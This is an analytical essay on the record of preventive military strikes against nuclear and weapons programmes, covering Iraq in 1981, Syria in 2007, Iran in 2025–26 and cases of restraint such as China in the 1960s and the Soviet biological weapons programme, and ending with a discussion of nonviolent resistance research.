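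Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes up to 2012, Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The finding that peacetime raids cause a modest delay therefore rests on two attacks by the same air force. Two cases are too few for statistical analysis to show much, so the details of each matter more than the average.

Judging attacks only by the delay they cause also ignores reactions that leave the attacker worse off. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, objects that research on such policies usually asks only whether they succeeded or failed, and so overlooks these reactions. The raid on Iraq shows why these reactions matter.

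### Osirak

Iraq wanted to buy a type of French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor less suited to making plutonium. As Reiter (2005) recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Saddam Hussein said publicly that year that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build an atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. The raid killed eleven people.

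How much the attack achieved depends first on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The estimates that Reiter collects differ by a factor of eight. The table applies them to nine years of operation, from 1982 through 1990, at an assumed 5 kg of plutonium per bomb.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Complete bombs' worth by 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 1 |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 3 |
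| France | 4 kg | 7 |
| Israel | 8 kg | 14 |

These totals are probably too high, because five kilograms is enough only for a sophisticated design, which Iraq may not have been able to make. The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one bomb.

All these figures assume that nobody would have noticed the plutonium production. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were due to visit as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it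 off.

Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, also had a case. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, and it could have done so again. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site then, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This evidence makes it unlikely that Iraq could have produced many bombs at Osirak, but it does less to rule out a single bomb, because the safeguards depended on France remaining vigilant for a decade while Iraq was fighting a long war.

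Iraq's response is the strongest evidence against the raid. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack had "mixed effects". It destroyed a reactor that might have produced plutonium, but it also set off a covert weapons programme in place of an earlier effort with little direction. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the effort after the raid as far more focused and determined. When the 1991 war interrupted it, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

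Historians can still disagree about how much of this Israel caused. If Saddam had ordered a bomb in 1979, as Reiter reports, the raid strengthened an ambition he already had. Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 also gave him a reason to want the weapon whatever Israel did. But Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that after the raid Saddam put more resources into the programme and hid it. The raid therefore replaced a reactor full of French technicians with plants that nobody was monitoring.

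Defenders of the raid say it delayed Iraq's programme when a delay mattered. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that it had set Iraq back by as many as 15 years. Reiter quotes a more careful argument from Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council. Pollack accepted that the raid only delayed the programme, but thought the delay was enough to leave Saddam without a bomb during the wars with Iran and over Kuwait. Sanctions and inspections after 1991 then stopped him from getting one. Fuhrmann and Kreps add that the raid made the programme disreputable, and that France refused to help with Iraq's nuclear work afterwards. Reiter doubts this because France was already moving towards stricter controls under its new president, François Mitterrand.

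Pollack's argument is the best one for the raid because it holds even if the delay was short, but it also shows how much depended on luck. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before his secret programme had succeeded, and the invasion led to the war and inspections that ended the programme. No Israeli planner in 1981 could have counted on that. If Saddam had waited a few years longer, Iraq might have got a bomb from secret plants, and people would now remember the raid as the mistake that caused it. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, an otherwise fairly favourable study, concludes that the strike delayed Iraq's programme without dissuading Saddam, which seems about right. The scholarly blog Duck of Minerva quotes the stronger but false claim that the raid halted his nuclear ambitions "forever".

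### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, in the east of the country, with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started up. Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. As far as anyone knows, Syria never built another reactor, and Bashar al-Assad's government had no nuclear weapons when it fell in December 2024.

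Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor is the strongest example of a strike that worked. 19FortyFive, an American defence website, cites it as the exception to a pattern in which attacks delay determined governments but rarely stop them. Defenders of the raid also point out that Islamic State controlled much of the surrounding province from 2014, so the raid may have kept the group from capturing a reactor.

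Several things made al-Kibar easier than other targets. Everything important seems to have been in one building, which Israel had found. Syria depended on North Korea for the design and could not easily replace it. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, which let Assad pretend that nothing worth avenging had happened. In the data for *Turning a Blind Eye*, a newer collection of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023, Horschig observes that few countries openly admit to using force in this way.

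The diplomatic reaction was also milder than the American government had expected. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the raid would be militarily simple but would create "severe blowback", and he declined. Hardly any leaders condemned Israel when it carried out the raid itself, according to Fuhrmann, and some observers concluded that other governments were secretly pleased.

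The strike very probably ended Syria's reactor project, but even here it is hard to say how much danger that removed, because nobody knows how likely the project was to produce a weapon. A reactor makes plutonium inside its fuel, and a state needs a separate plant to extract it. Investigators found no such plant in Syria, so either Syria had hidden one well or it was still a long way from a bomb.

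### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a much harder target. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps gave reasons to think bombing its programme would not work well. Iran had spread the programme over many sites, and it might have secret ones, as Iraq had in 1991. It relied less on foreign suppliers than Iraq and Syria had. It also had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly.

They thought an attack unlikely too, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That changed in 2024, when the two countries fired missiles at each other's territory. The attack a year later therefore fits their account of when states strike better than it fits their forecast.

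Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium. A power station needs only a few per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67 per cent, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Iran later built up a stockpile at 60 per cent, by which point most of the work of reaching 90 per cent is done.

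On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* (2026). On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States also struck the main nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The campaign lasted 12 days, and President Donald Trump announced that it had "obliterated" Iran's programme.

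Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel started a second, much larger war. Trump has long insisted that its purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. His belief that a second war was necessary is hard to reconcile with his description of the first.

The harm has spread far beyond the nuclear sites. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead in the 12-day war of 2025, and about 30 people died in Israel. The heaviest fighting of the 2026 war wound down in April, but the war did not end. In November the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) cited an NBC report that American forces were still hitting Iranian targets and that Iran was retaliating almost daily, mostly without either side announcing it publicly. Iran's targets included oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed before the war, and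 the United States was blockading Iran by sea. In mid-November American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm island, and Bahrain and Kuwait were intercepting drones and other aerial attacks, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The fighting also damaged data centres in the Gulf.

Fuhrmann had written years earlier that American officials needed to consider the risk of Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz. Such consequences make the Osirak attack, which killed eleven people, a poor guide to what an attack on a large, dispersed programme involves.

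The June 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all of its enrichment plants except the new one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attacks also wrecked buildings at Isfahan where Iran converted uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.

Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the strikes. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that between 265 and 287 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is under rubble at Isfahan, up to 80 kg is at Fordow, and the rest is at Natanz. Iran keeps most of it as gas in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, so a small crew could move it without heavy equipment. American intelligence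 agencies reportedly think that Iranian workers can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

### What inspectors could establish

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day. Since then it has had no access to the bombed sites. In its report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the agency said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or account for 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that he could not rule out diversion of the material from peaceful uses.

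Inspectors have returned only to the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and is not a serious concern. The Business Times reports two visits there in three months, while JNS reports one since June 2025.

The IAEA is increasingly worried about the new plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the attackers bombed, but the agency does not know exactly where it is, whether it works or whether it contains nuclear material. If the bombing had started a few days later, inspectors would probably have seen inside it.

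In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Russia and China objected. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026). China and Russia took Iran's side, saying in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats had stopped and Iran had credible assurances that they would not start again. Al-Manar (2026), the television station of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, published the statement in translation.

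Iran's main argument is that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. In a note published by the Iranian state agency Young Journalists Club (2026), Iran's mission in Vienna pointed out that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would see whatever the inspectors learned. Washington had also offered a $20 million reward for information on Iran's nuclear work. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026) reports his claim that Iran would let the inspectors back into every site under pre-war conditions.

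In a December editorial, *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall*, The Jewish Press (2026) answered that no clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections depend on a political statement, and that openness is the surest protection against attack. The first point is good, since Iran's duties under the treaty did not disappear when its 2015 agreement collapsed, and it had no convincing civilian use for so much uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The second is hard to accept after June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran while inspectors were visiting the country almost daily, and on the day they were due to see its newest plant. Iran had hidden things before, but its government can hardly have concluded that inspections prevent attacks.

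### Success or failure

Supporters of the strikes can point out that the plants are wrecked and that nobody has found an Iranian bomb. In 2025 Iran could have turned its uranium, enriched to 60 per cent, into weapons material within weeks, using centrifuges that were already running. Most of those centrifuges are gone. The stockpile is still enough for nine or ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, but to do that Iran needs a working plant, access to the cylinders that hold it, and a way to avoid detection by the aircraft and satellites that watch its sites. If Iran's leaders had been about to build a weapon, the strikes may well have stopped them.

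That "if" is a weak point in the argument. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies told Congress that they did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Iran may have wanted the ability to build one quickly as a bargaining chip and a deterrent, without intending to use it. In that case Iran would have had no bomb in late 2026 even if it had not been attacked. The fact that there is no known bomb is also much weaker evidence than it used to be, because inspectors can no longer look for signs of one.

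Critics argue that the attacks gave Iran stronger reasons to build a bomb. It has now suffered two wars in which a nuclear arsenal might have protected it. The attackers also killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden in Islam, although people disagree about how much this ruling restrained the programme. Eslami says that Iran put sites underground because of American and Israeli threats (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). If so, the threats alone made the programme harder to destroy.

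All this is evidence that Iran's leaders have a motive to build a bomb, but it doesn't show that they have decided to. Fear of another attack could also persuade them that a secret dash for the bomb is too dangerous. A threat of preventive war should have this effect on a rival that expects to be caught.

An article from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argues for preventive action, which makes its test of success especially useful. It would judge the policy by whether Tehran decides to halt the activities that could lead to a nuclear weapon, not by how much the bombing destroys. The policy had not passed this test by the end of November 2026. On 21 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line".

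Inspectors could settle a good part of the argument if they got in. The most important evidence would be how many cylinders of enriched uranium they found. If 440.9 kg is enough for about ten bombs, 44 kg is enough for one, so the agency would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the stockpile to rule out even a single weapon. Finding every cylinder where it was in June 2025 would strongly support the case for the strikes, because it would mean Iran had left its best route to a bomb unused for well over a year. If cylinders were missing and centrifuges were running in the Isfahan tunnels, the strikes would have moved the most dangerous part of the programme from sites under daily inspection to hidden ones.

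Even if inspectors accounted for all of Iran's uranium, they could not tell from it whether the country's leaders had ordered work on a warhead. Outsiders would need documents, intercepted messages or defectors to find that out. Much of the best evidence about how the Osirak raid affected Iraq came from former Iraqi scientists, more than twenty years later.

From what people knew in early December 2026, the strikes had severely damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium and had made it much harder to find out what Iran was doing. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations quoted by Ynet, thought that "the capability is largely still there." She underrates the loss of the plants, but she is right that the uranium and the expertise were the hardest things to replace, and the strikes destroyed neither. Nothing that has happened in Iran since the American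 strikes in 2025 contradicts the common view that attacks can delay a nuclear programme but cannot end one that a government is determined to continue. A Reuters analysis published on the day of those strikes, *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development*, described this view.

### When delay is worth having

Strikes have worked best against programmes that were young, depended on foreign suppliers and had one essential building whose location the attacker knew, as in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran's programme in 2025 was advanced, with many sites, its own engineers and a stockpile it could move. The Belfer Center brief similarly distinguishes bombing a research reactor that might one day contribute to a weapon from bombing a state that is mastering every stage of the process. The effects may be very different, because such a state can recover faster and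 already knows what to do next.

Strikes are therefore most effective early in a programme. Kreps and Fuhrmann call this a paradox, because early strikes are also the hardest to justify in law and the most likely to bring condemnation. False alarms are more likely at that stage, and liability is harder to establish, since the rival's leaders may not have decided to build a weapon yet. By the time a government has good evidence, the programme has often spread to several sites.

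A successful early strike usually gains delay, and delay alone is worth less than it seems. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival will decide to build a bomb. If it does, it could have one immediately, and each year it has one carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. The table gives the chance of such a war within 50 years. It does not include deaths from the strike itself.

| Policy | Chance that the rival builds a bomb | Chance of nuclear war within 50 years |
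|---|---|---|
| No strike | 40% | 15.8% |
| Strike that delays the bomb by 3 years | 40% | 15.1% |
| The same strike, but the rival becomes more determined | 60% | 22.6% |
| The same strike, followed by a settlement that makes a bomb less attractive | 20% | 7.5% |

The three-year delay lowers the risk of war by less than one percentage point. If the strike raises the chance that the rival builds a bomb from 40 to just over 42 per cent, the benefit disappears. Even the 15-year delay that Barak claimed for Osirak would not make up for a rise to 60 per cent, since the risk would still be about 17.8 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. Over several decades, whether a state wants the bomb matters far more than a delay of a few years.

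Striking again whenever the rival rebuilds would extend the delay, and against a weak country with a few visible sites this might work for a long time. But the rival learns from each attack where not to build, and it may expel the inspectors who told outsiders where things were. The United States and Israel needed a much larger war in 2026 than in 2025, and after it they still did not know where all the uranium was.

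A short delay is very valuable if something useful happens in the meantime. The rival's government may fall, as Syria's did, or it may accept limits in exchange for security or trade. In Iraq, the war over Kuwait led to inspections with the authority to dismantle the programme. Nothing comparable has happened so far in the time gained in June 2025. Another war broke out after eight months, and by November 2026 negotiations over the nuclear programme had not properly begun. Trump had just suggested that he did not need a deal, while Iran refused to discuss its programme until the war was formally over and the United States had accepted its terms on the blockade, reparations and frozen assets. Iran's engineers also need time to dig out the cylinders and build new centrifuges, so the longer negotiations are put off, the more the delay may benefit them.

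## What holding back has led to

Deciding not to attack a weapons programme is also a gamble, and people can misjudge it in the same way they can misjudge an attack. If no disaster follows, they tend to credit restraint, although the rival may never have been dangerous or everyone may have been lucky.

### China's bomb

In the early 1960s American leaders watched China, whose government was hostile and secretive, come close to getting the bomb. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". A Pentagon report quoted in *Military action to curb China's power debated*, in The Irish Times, warned that China would soon be able to destroy much of the United States unless someone interfered, and that any serious clash might then kill 100 million people.

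Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later claimed that officials had only talked about attacking China's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) used newly declassified papers to show that they had done much more. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, from propaganda to a tactical nuclear strike. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's ruler. According to Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014), the head of the American arms control agency mentioned an "accidental drop", which presumably meant a bombing that nobody would admit to.

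The Soviet Union would not help. Khrushchev told Harriman that the bomb would make China more restrained, because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, was writing the first careful studies of the question. He argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. In his view, China could not hit back if the United States attacked, and it probably wanted the weapon to deter an attack on its own territory.

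In April 1964 Johnson examined the options for an attack. He thought destroying the plants would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb and might discourage Japan too. But the attackers might not know about every site, and a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test its first nuclear bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. He did not rule out bombing China's nuclear plants if war broke out for some other reason, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, approached the Soviet ambassador about joint action ten days later but made no progress. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

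The president held back out of prudence, partly because he faced an election in November and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think nobody can know whether Kennedy would have attacked if he had lived.

An attack might also have hit the wrong target. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. Kennedy had asked about landing commandos there. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson's study described that plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had produced its first suitable uranium three months before he finished writing. In late August 1964 the analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one within eight weeks.

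The table compares the main American fears with what happened later.

| Fear in the early 1960s | What happened after 1964 |
|---|---|
| China would become more aggressive | It fought the Soviet Union in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but the bomb does not seem to have been the reason for either |
| The United States would lose its position in Asia | It kept its alliances with Japan and South Korea, and opened relations with China in the 1970s |
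| China would be able to kill millions of Americans | It could by the 1980s, but it has never used a nuclear weapon |
| Other Asian countries would build bombs | India tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan followed in 1998; Japan has not built one |

On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It kept its arsenal fairly small for decades but has expanded it quickly in recent years. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. No one can be that certain about a war that did not happen, but they are very probably right, since an attack would probably have gained a few years' delay at the risk of war with the most populous country in the world.

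However, the fear of proliferation was partly correct. China's bomb was one of India's reasons for wanting its own, India's programme was the main reason for Pakistan's, and China helped Pakistan build its weapon. Delaying China's bomb by four or five years might not have prevented any of this, but people who cite China as a success for restraint should count the danger of nuclear war in South Asia among the results.

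China is also a favourable example of holding back, but North Korea is less clearly one. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but instead made an agreement that froze the plant. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Holding back may still have been right, because a strike could have started a war that devastated Seoul.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

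On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) finds that the bomb had little apparent influence on China's decision, although an attack on a superpower by a country with only a few nuclear weapons looked like the recklessness that Kennedy had feared. A few months before the attack, China's leader, Mao Zedong, had told a visitor that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power. Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces on the border.

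The Soviet Union then raised the idea of attacking China's nuclear facilities, as the United States had in 1963. In June Soviet bombers practised such attacks. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed the facilities. The State Department thought the chance of a strike was well below 50 per cent. Its analysts reasoned that Moscow could not be sure of destroying all of China's weapons, that China would rebuild, and that an attack might lead to a long war. Historians still do not know whether Soviet leaders meant to attack or only wanted China to think so.

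China ignored the early Soviet threats but took them seriously after 27 August, when the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. A few weeks later China agreed to border talks, which Gerson considers a rare success for nuclear threats intended to make a rival act.

The threats worked, but they also led Chinese leaders to believe that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Mao and his colleagues left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Gerson thinks this greatly increased the chance that a nuclear war would start by accident. A government that threatens preventive war therefore runs some of the risks of war even if it never intends to fight.

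The crisis also shows that a large army can make up for a weak arsenal. The CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, which a capable enemy might have destroyed in a first strike. China relied mainly on the prospect of an endless conventional war against its enormous population.

### Biological weapons and a rival that cheated

The American decision to give up biological weapons is a harder test for restraint. On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its offensive programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final wording of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which left out the on-site inspections and the ban on research that Britain had proposed.

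The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if leaders expected a major war. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

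Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax from a military plant killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not learn the programme's scale until a defector told them in October 1989. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed.

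Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992 and promised to close it. Russia agreed to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Western aid was more successful at the Biopreparat plants, where it paid for conversion to civilian work and gave foreigners access.

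This should discourage anyone who hoped that American restraint would persuade the Soviet Union to do the same. But the Soviet Union may not have believed that the United States was holding back. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after November 1969 some of it claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. Other American agencies found out in 1971 and stopped the deception.

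Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, thought this deception might have led to the huge expansion of its anthrax work. But Leitenberg concluded in his testimony that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both can be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still make more anthrax because it thought its rival was making some. Soviet documents do not settle the question. Because of the deception, this case is not a clean test of how a rival responds to unilateral restraint.

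The United States also lost little by giving up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its own in war, and its delivery systems could not reach the mainland United States outside Alaska. Europe and China were in more danger. American nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to attack Europe with germs, and an American stock of anthrax would have added little. The United States gave up one kind of weapon while keeping a more powerful one, so its experience is almost no evidence of what would happen to a country that gave up both.

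Preventive war would not have been a better response to the Soviet programme. Until 1989 Western leaders did not know what to bomb, and bombing dozens of sites in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons would have risked a far worse disaster. A treaty with inspections would have been a better alternative. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign, but its refusal would at least have been a warning.

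### The long nuclear peace

By the time China tested its bomb, the United States and the Soviet Union had each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. They never fought a nuclear war, but they came close several times. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The ships' crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm.

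*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use since 1962. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all 13 was about 51 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it was about 25 per cent, and at 20 per cent, about 5 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closest. Survivors of such incidents could always say that the safeguards had worked every time, whatever the risk had been, so this record does little to support optimism.

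Some philosophers think this selection effect makes survival very weak evidence of safety. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people will underestimate the likelihood of disasters that would have left nobody to record them. Suppose someone in 1949 thought the world was equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for several decades. By ordinary reasoning, decades without nuclear war should raise her confidence in the 90 per cent estimate from 50 to 75 per cent. On their argument, she should stay at 50 per cent if survivors could not have observed any other outcome.

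The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that people who survive decades of danger can learn something from their survival about how great the danger was. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if they had hit him. Nuclear war would probably also have left many survivors, especially in the early years, so the selection effect is weaker than for certain extinction. The long peace is evidence against very high yearly risks, but it doesn't show whether the risk was small or negligible.

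Political scientists disagree about whether this peace would continue if more countries had the bomb. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a gradual spread could make the world more stable. He reasoned that leaders start wars when they think they can win with acceptable losses, and that nuclear weapons make it obvious they might lose everything. A country can deter an attack with only a few weapons that might survive it, because no sensible enemy would risk losing even one or two cities.

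Scott Sagan replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and do not always behave like sensible individuals. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he documented accidents and false alarms in the American arsenal, one of the best funded in the world. He also argued that military officers tend to favour preventive war and may neglect to protect their weapons against a first strike, so new nuclear states could go through a dangerous period before deterrence becomes reliable.

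China's early years as a nuclear power support parts of both Waltz's and Sagan's arguments. The Soviet Union held back despite its overwhelming superiority, as Waltz would expect. But China's weapons were still vulnerable five years after its first test, and its leaders panicked, which is closer to what Sagan would expect. Sagan's claim that military officers favor preventive war more than civilians do fits the American debate badly. In April 1963 General Curtis LeMay, acting for the Joint Chiefs, called open military force against China "unrealistic", while Kennedy and Bundy, both civilians, were the most eager to act.

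India and Pakistan are a harder case for Waltz. They fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, only a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz could say that the bomb kept the fighting limited. Sagan could answer that it did not stop Pakistan from sending troops across the Line of Control. On the whole, Sagan has the better argument, because Waltz's position requires nuclear states to avoid disaster for as long as they keep their weapons, and a single failure could kill more people than many ordinary wars.

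Advocates of preventive war can also cite the near misses, arguing that the danger of living with a rival's arsenal makes stopping the rival from getting one worth more. But the danger in these incidents came largely from forces ready to fire within minutes and from leaders who expected an attack. Governments can reduce that danger without a war, for example with direct telephone lines and slower launch procedures. Threatening to attack a rival's new arsenal would make its leaders keep their weapons more ready to fire, as China did in 1969.

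The long peace is much stronger evidence for deterrence as an alternative to preventive war than for pacifism or giving up weapons. The United States refrained from attacking Soviet and Chinese weapons plants, but it also threatened to kill millions of people if either country attacked. Robert Johnson's case for leaving China alone depended on American nuclear superiority, and NSC-68 rejected preventive war while calling for rearmament.

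The few countries that have given up nuclear weapons had very different experiences. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and nobody attacked it. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. Even so, the invasions seriously weaken the case that disarmament brings safety.

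### Nonviolent resistance to a conqueror

Pacifists need an answer to conquest that does not rely on deterrence. Many point to strikes, boycotts and mass refusal to obey, as Russell did in 1915 when he imagined a disarmed England under German occupation. The best-known evidence is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its main goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this measure, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

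Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones mainly because they are larger. Old people, parents and cautious people can join a strike but rarely join a guerrilla army, and the average nonviolent campaign had about four times as many members as the average violent one. A large and varied movement is more likely to include relatives and friends of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse orders. Shooting unarmed protesters can also turn people against the government.

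The comparison has a weakness, because people choose their methods partly according to their chances. Suppose that any campaign has a 70 per cent chance against a weak government and a 15 per cent chance against a strong one, whatever methods it uses. If 70 per cent of nonviolent campaigns but only 20 per cent of violent ones face weak governments, about 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones will succeed. The numbers are invented, but they match the actual difference even though nonviolence has no effect in this example. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to control for this using factors such as how democratic and powerful each government was, and nonviolent campaigns still had the advantage. But they could not measure everything that local people knew about a government's weakness.

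Critics also question which cases count. Governments can crush a peaceful movement before it grows large enough for historians to notice. Many campaigns classed as nonviolent also involved riots or had armed allies. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the data left out relevant campaigns and misclassified others, and that campaigns with some unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing, did at least as well as strictly peaceful ones. If he is right, the data are better evidence for mass movements without armies than for strict nonviolence.

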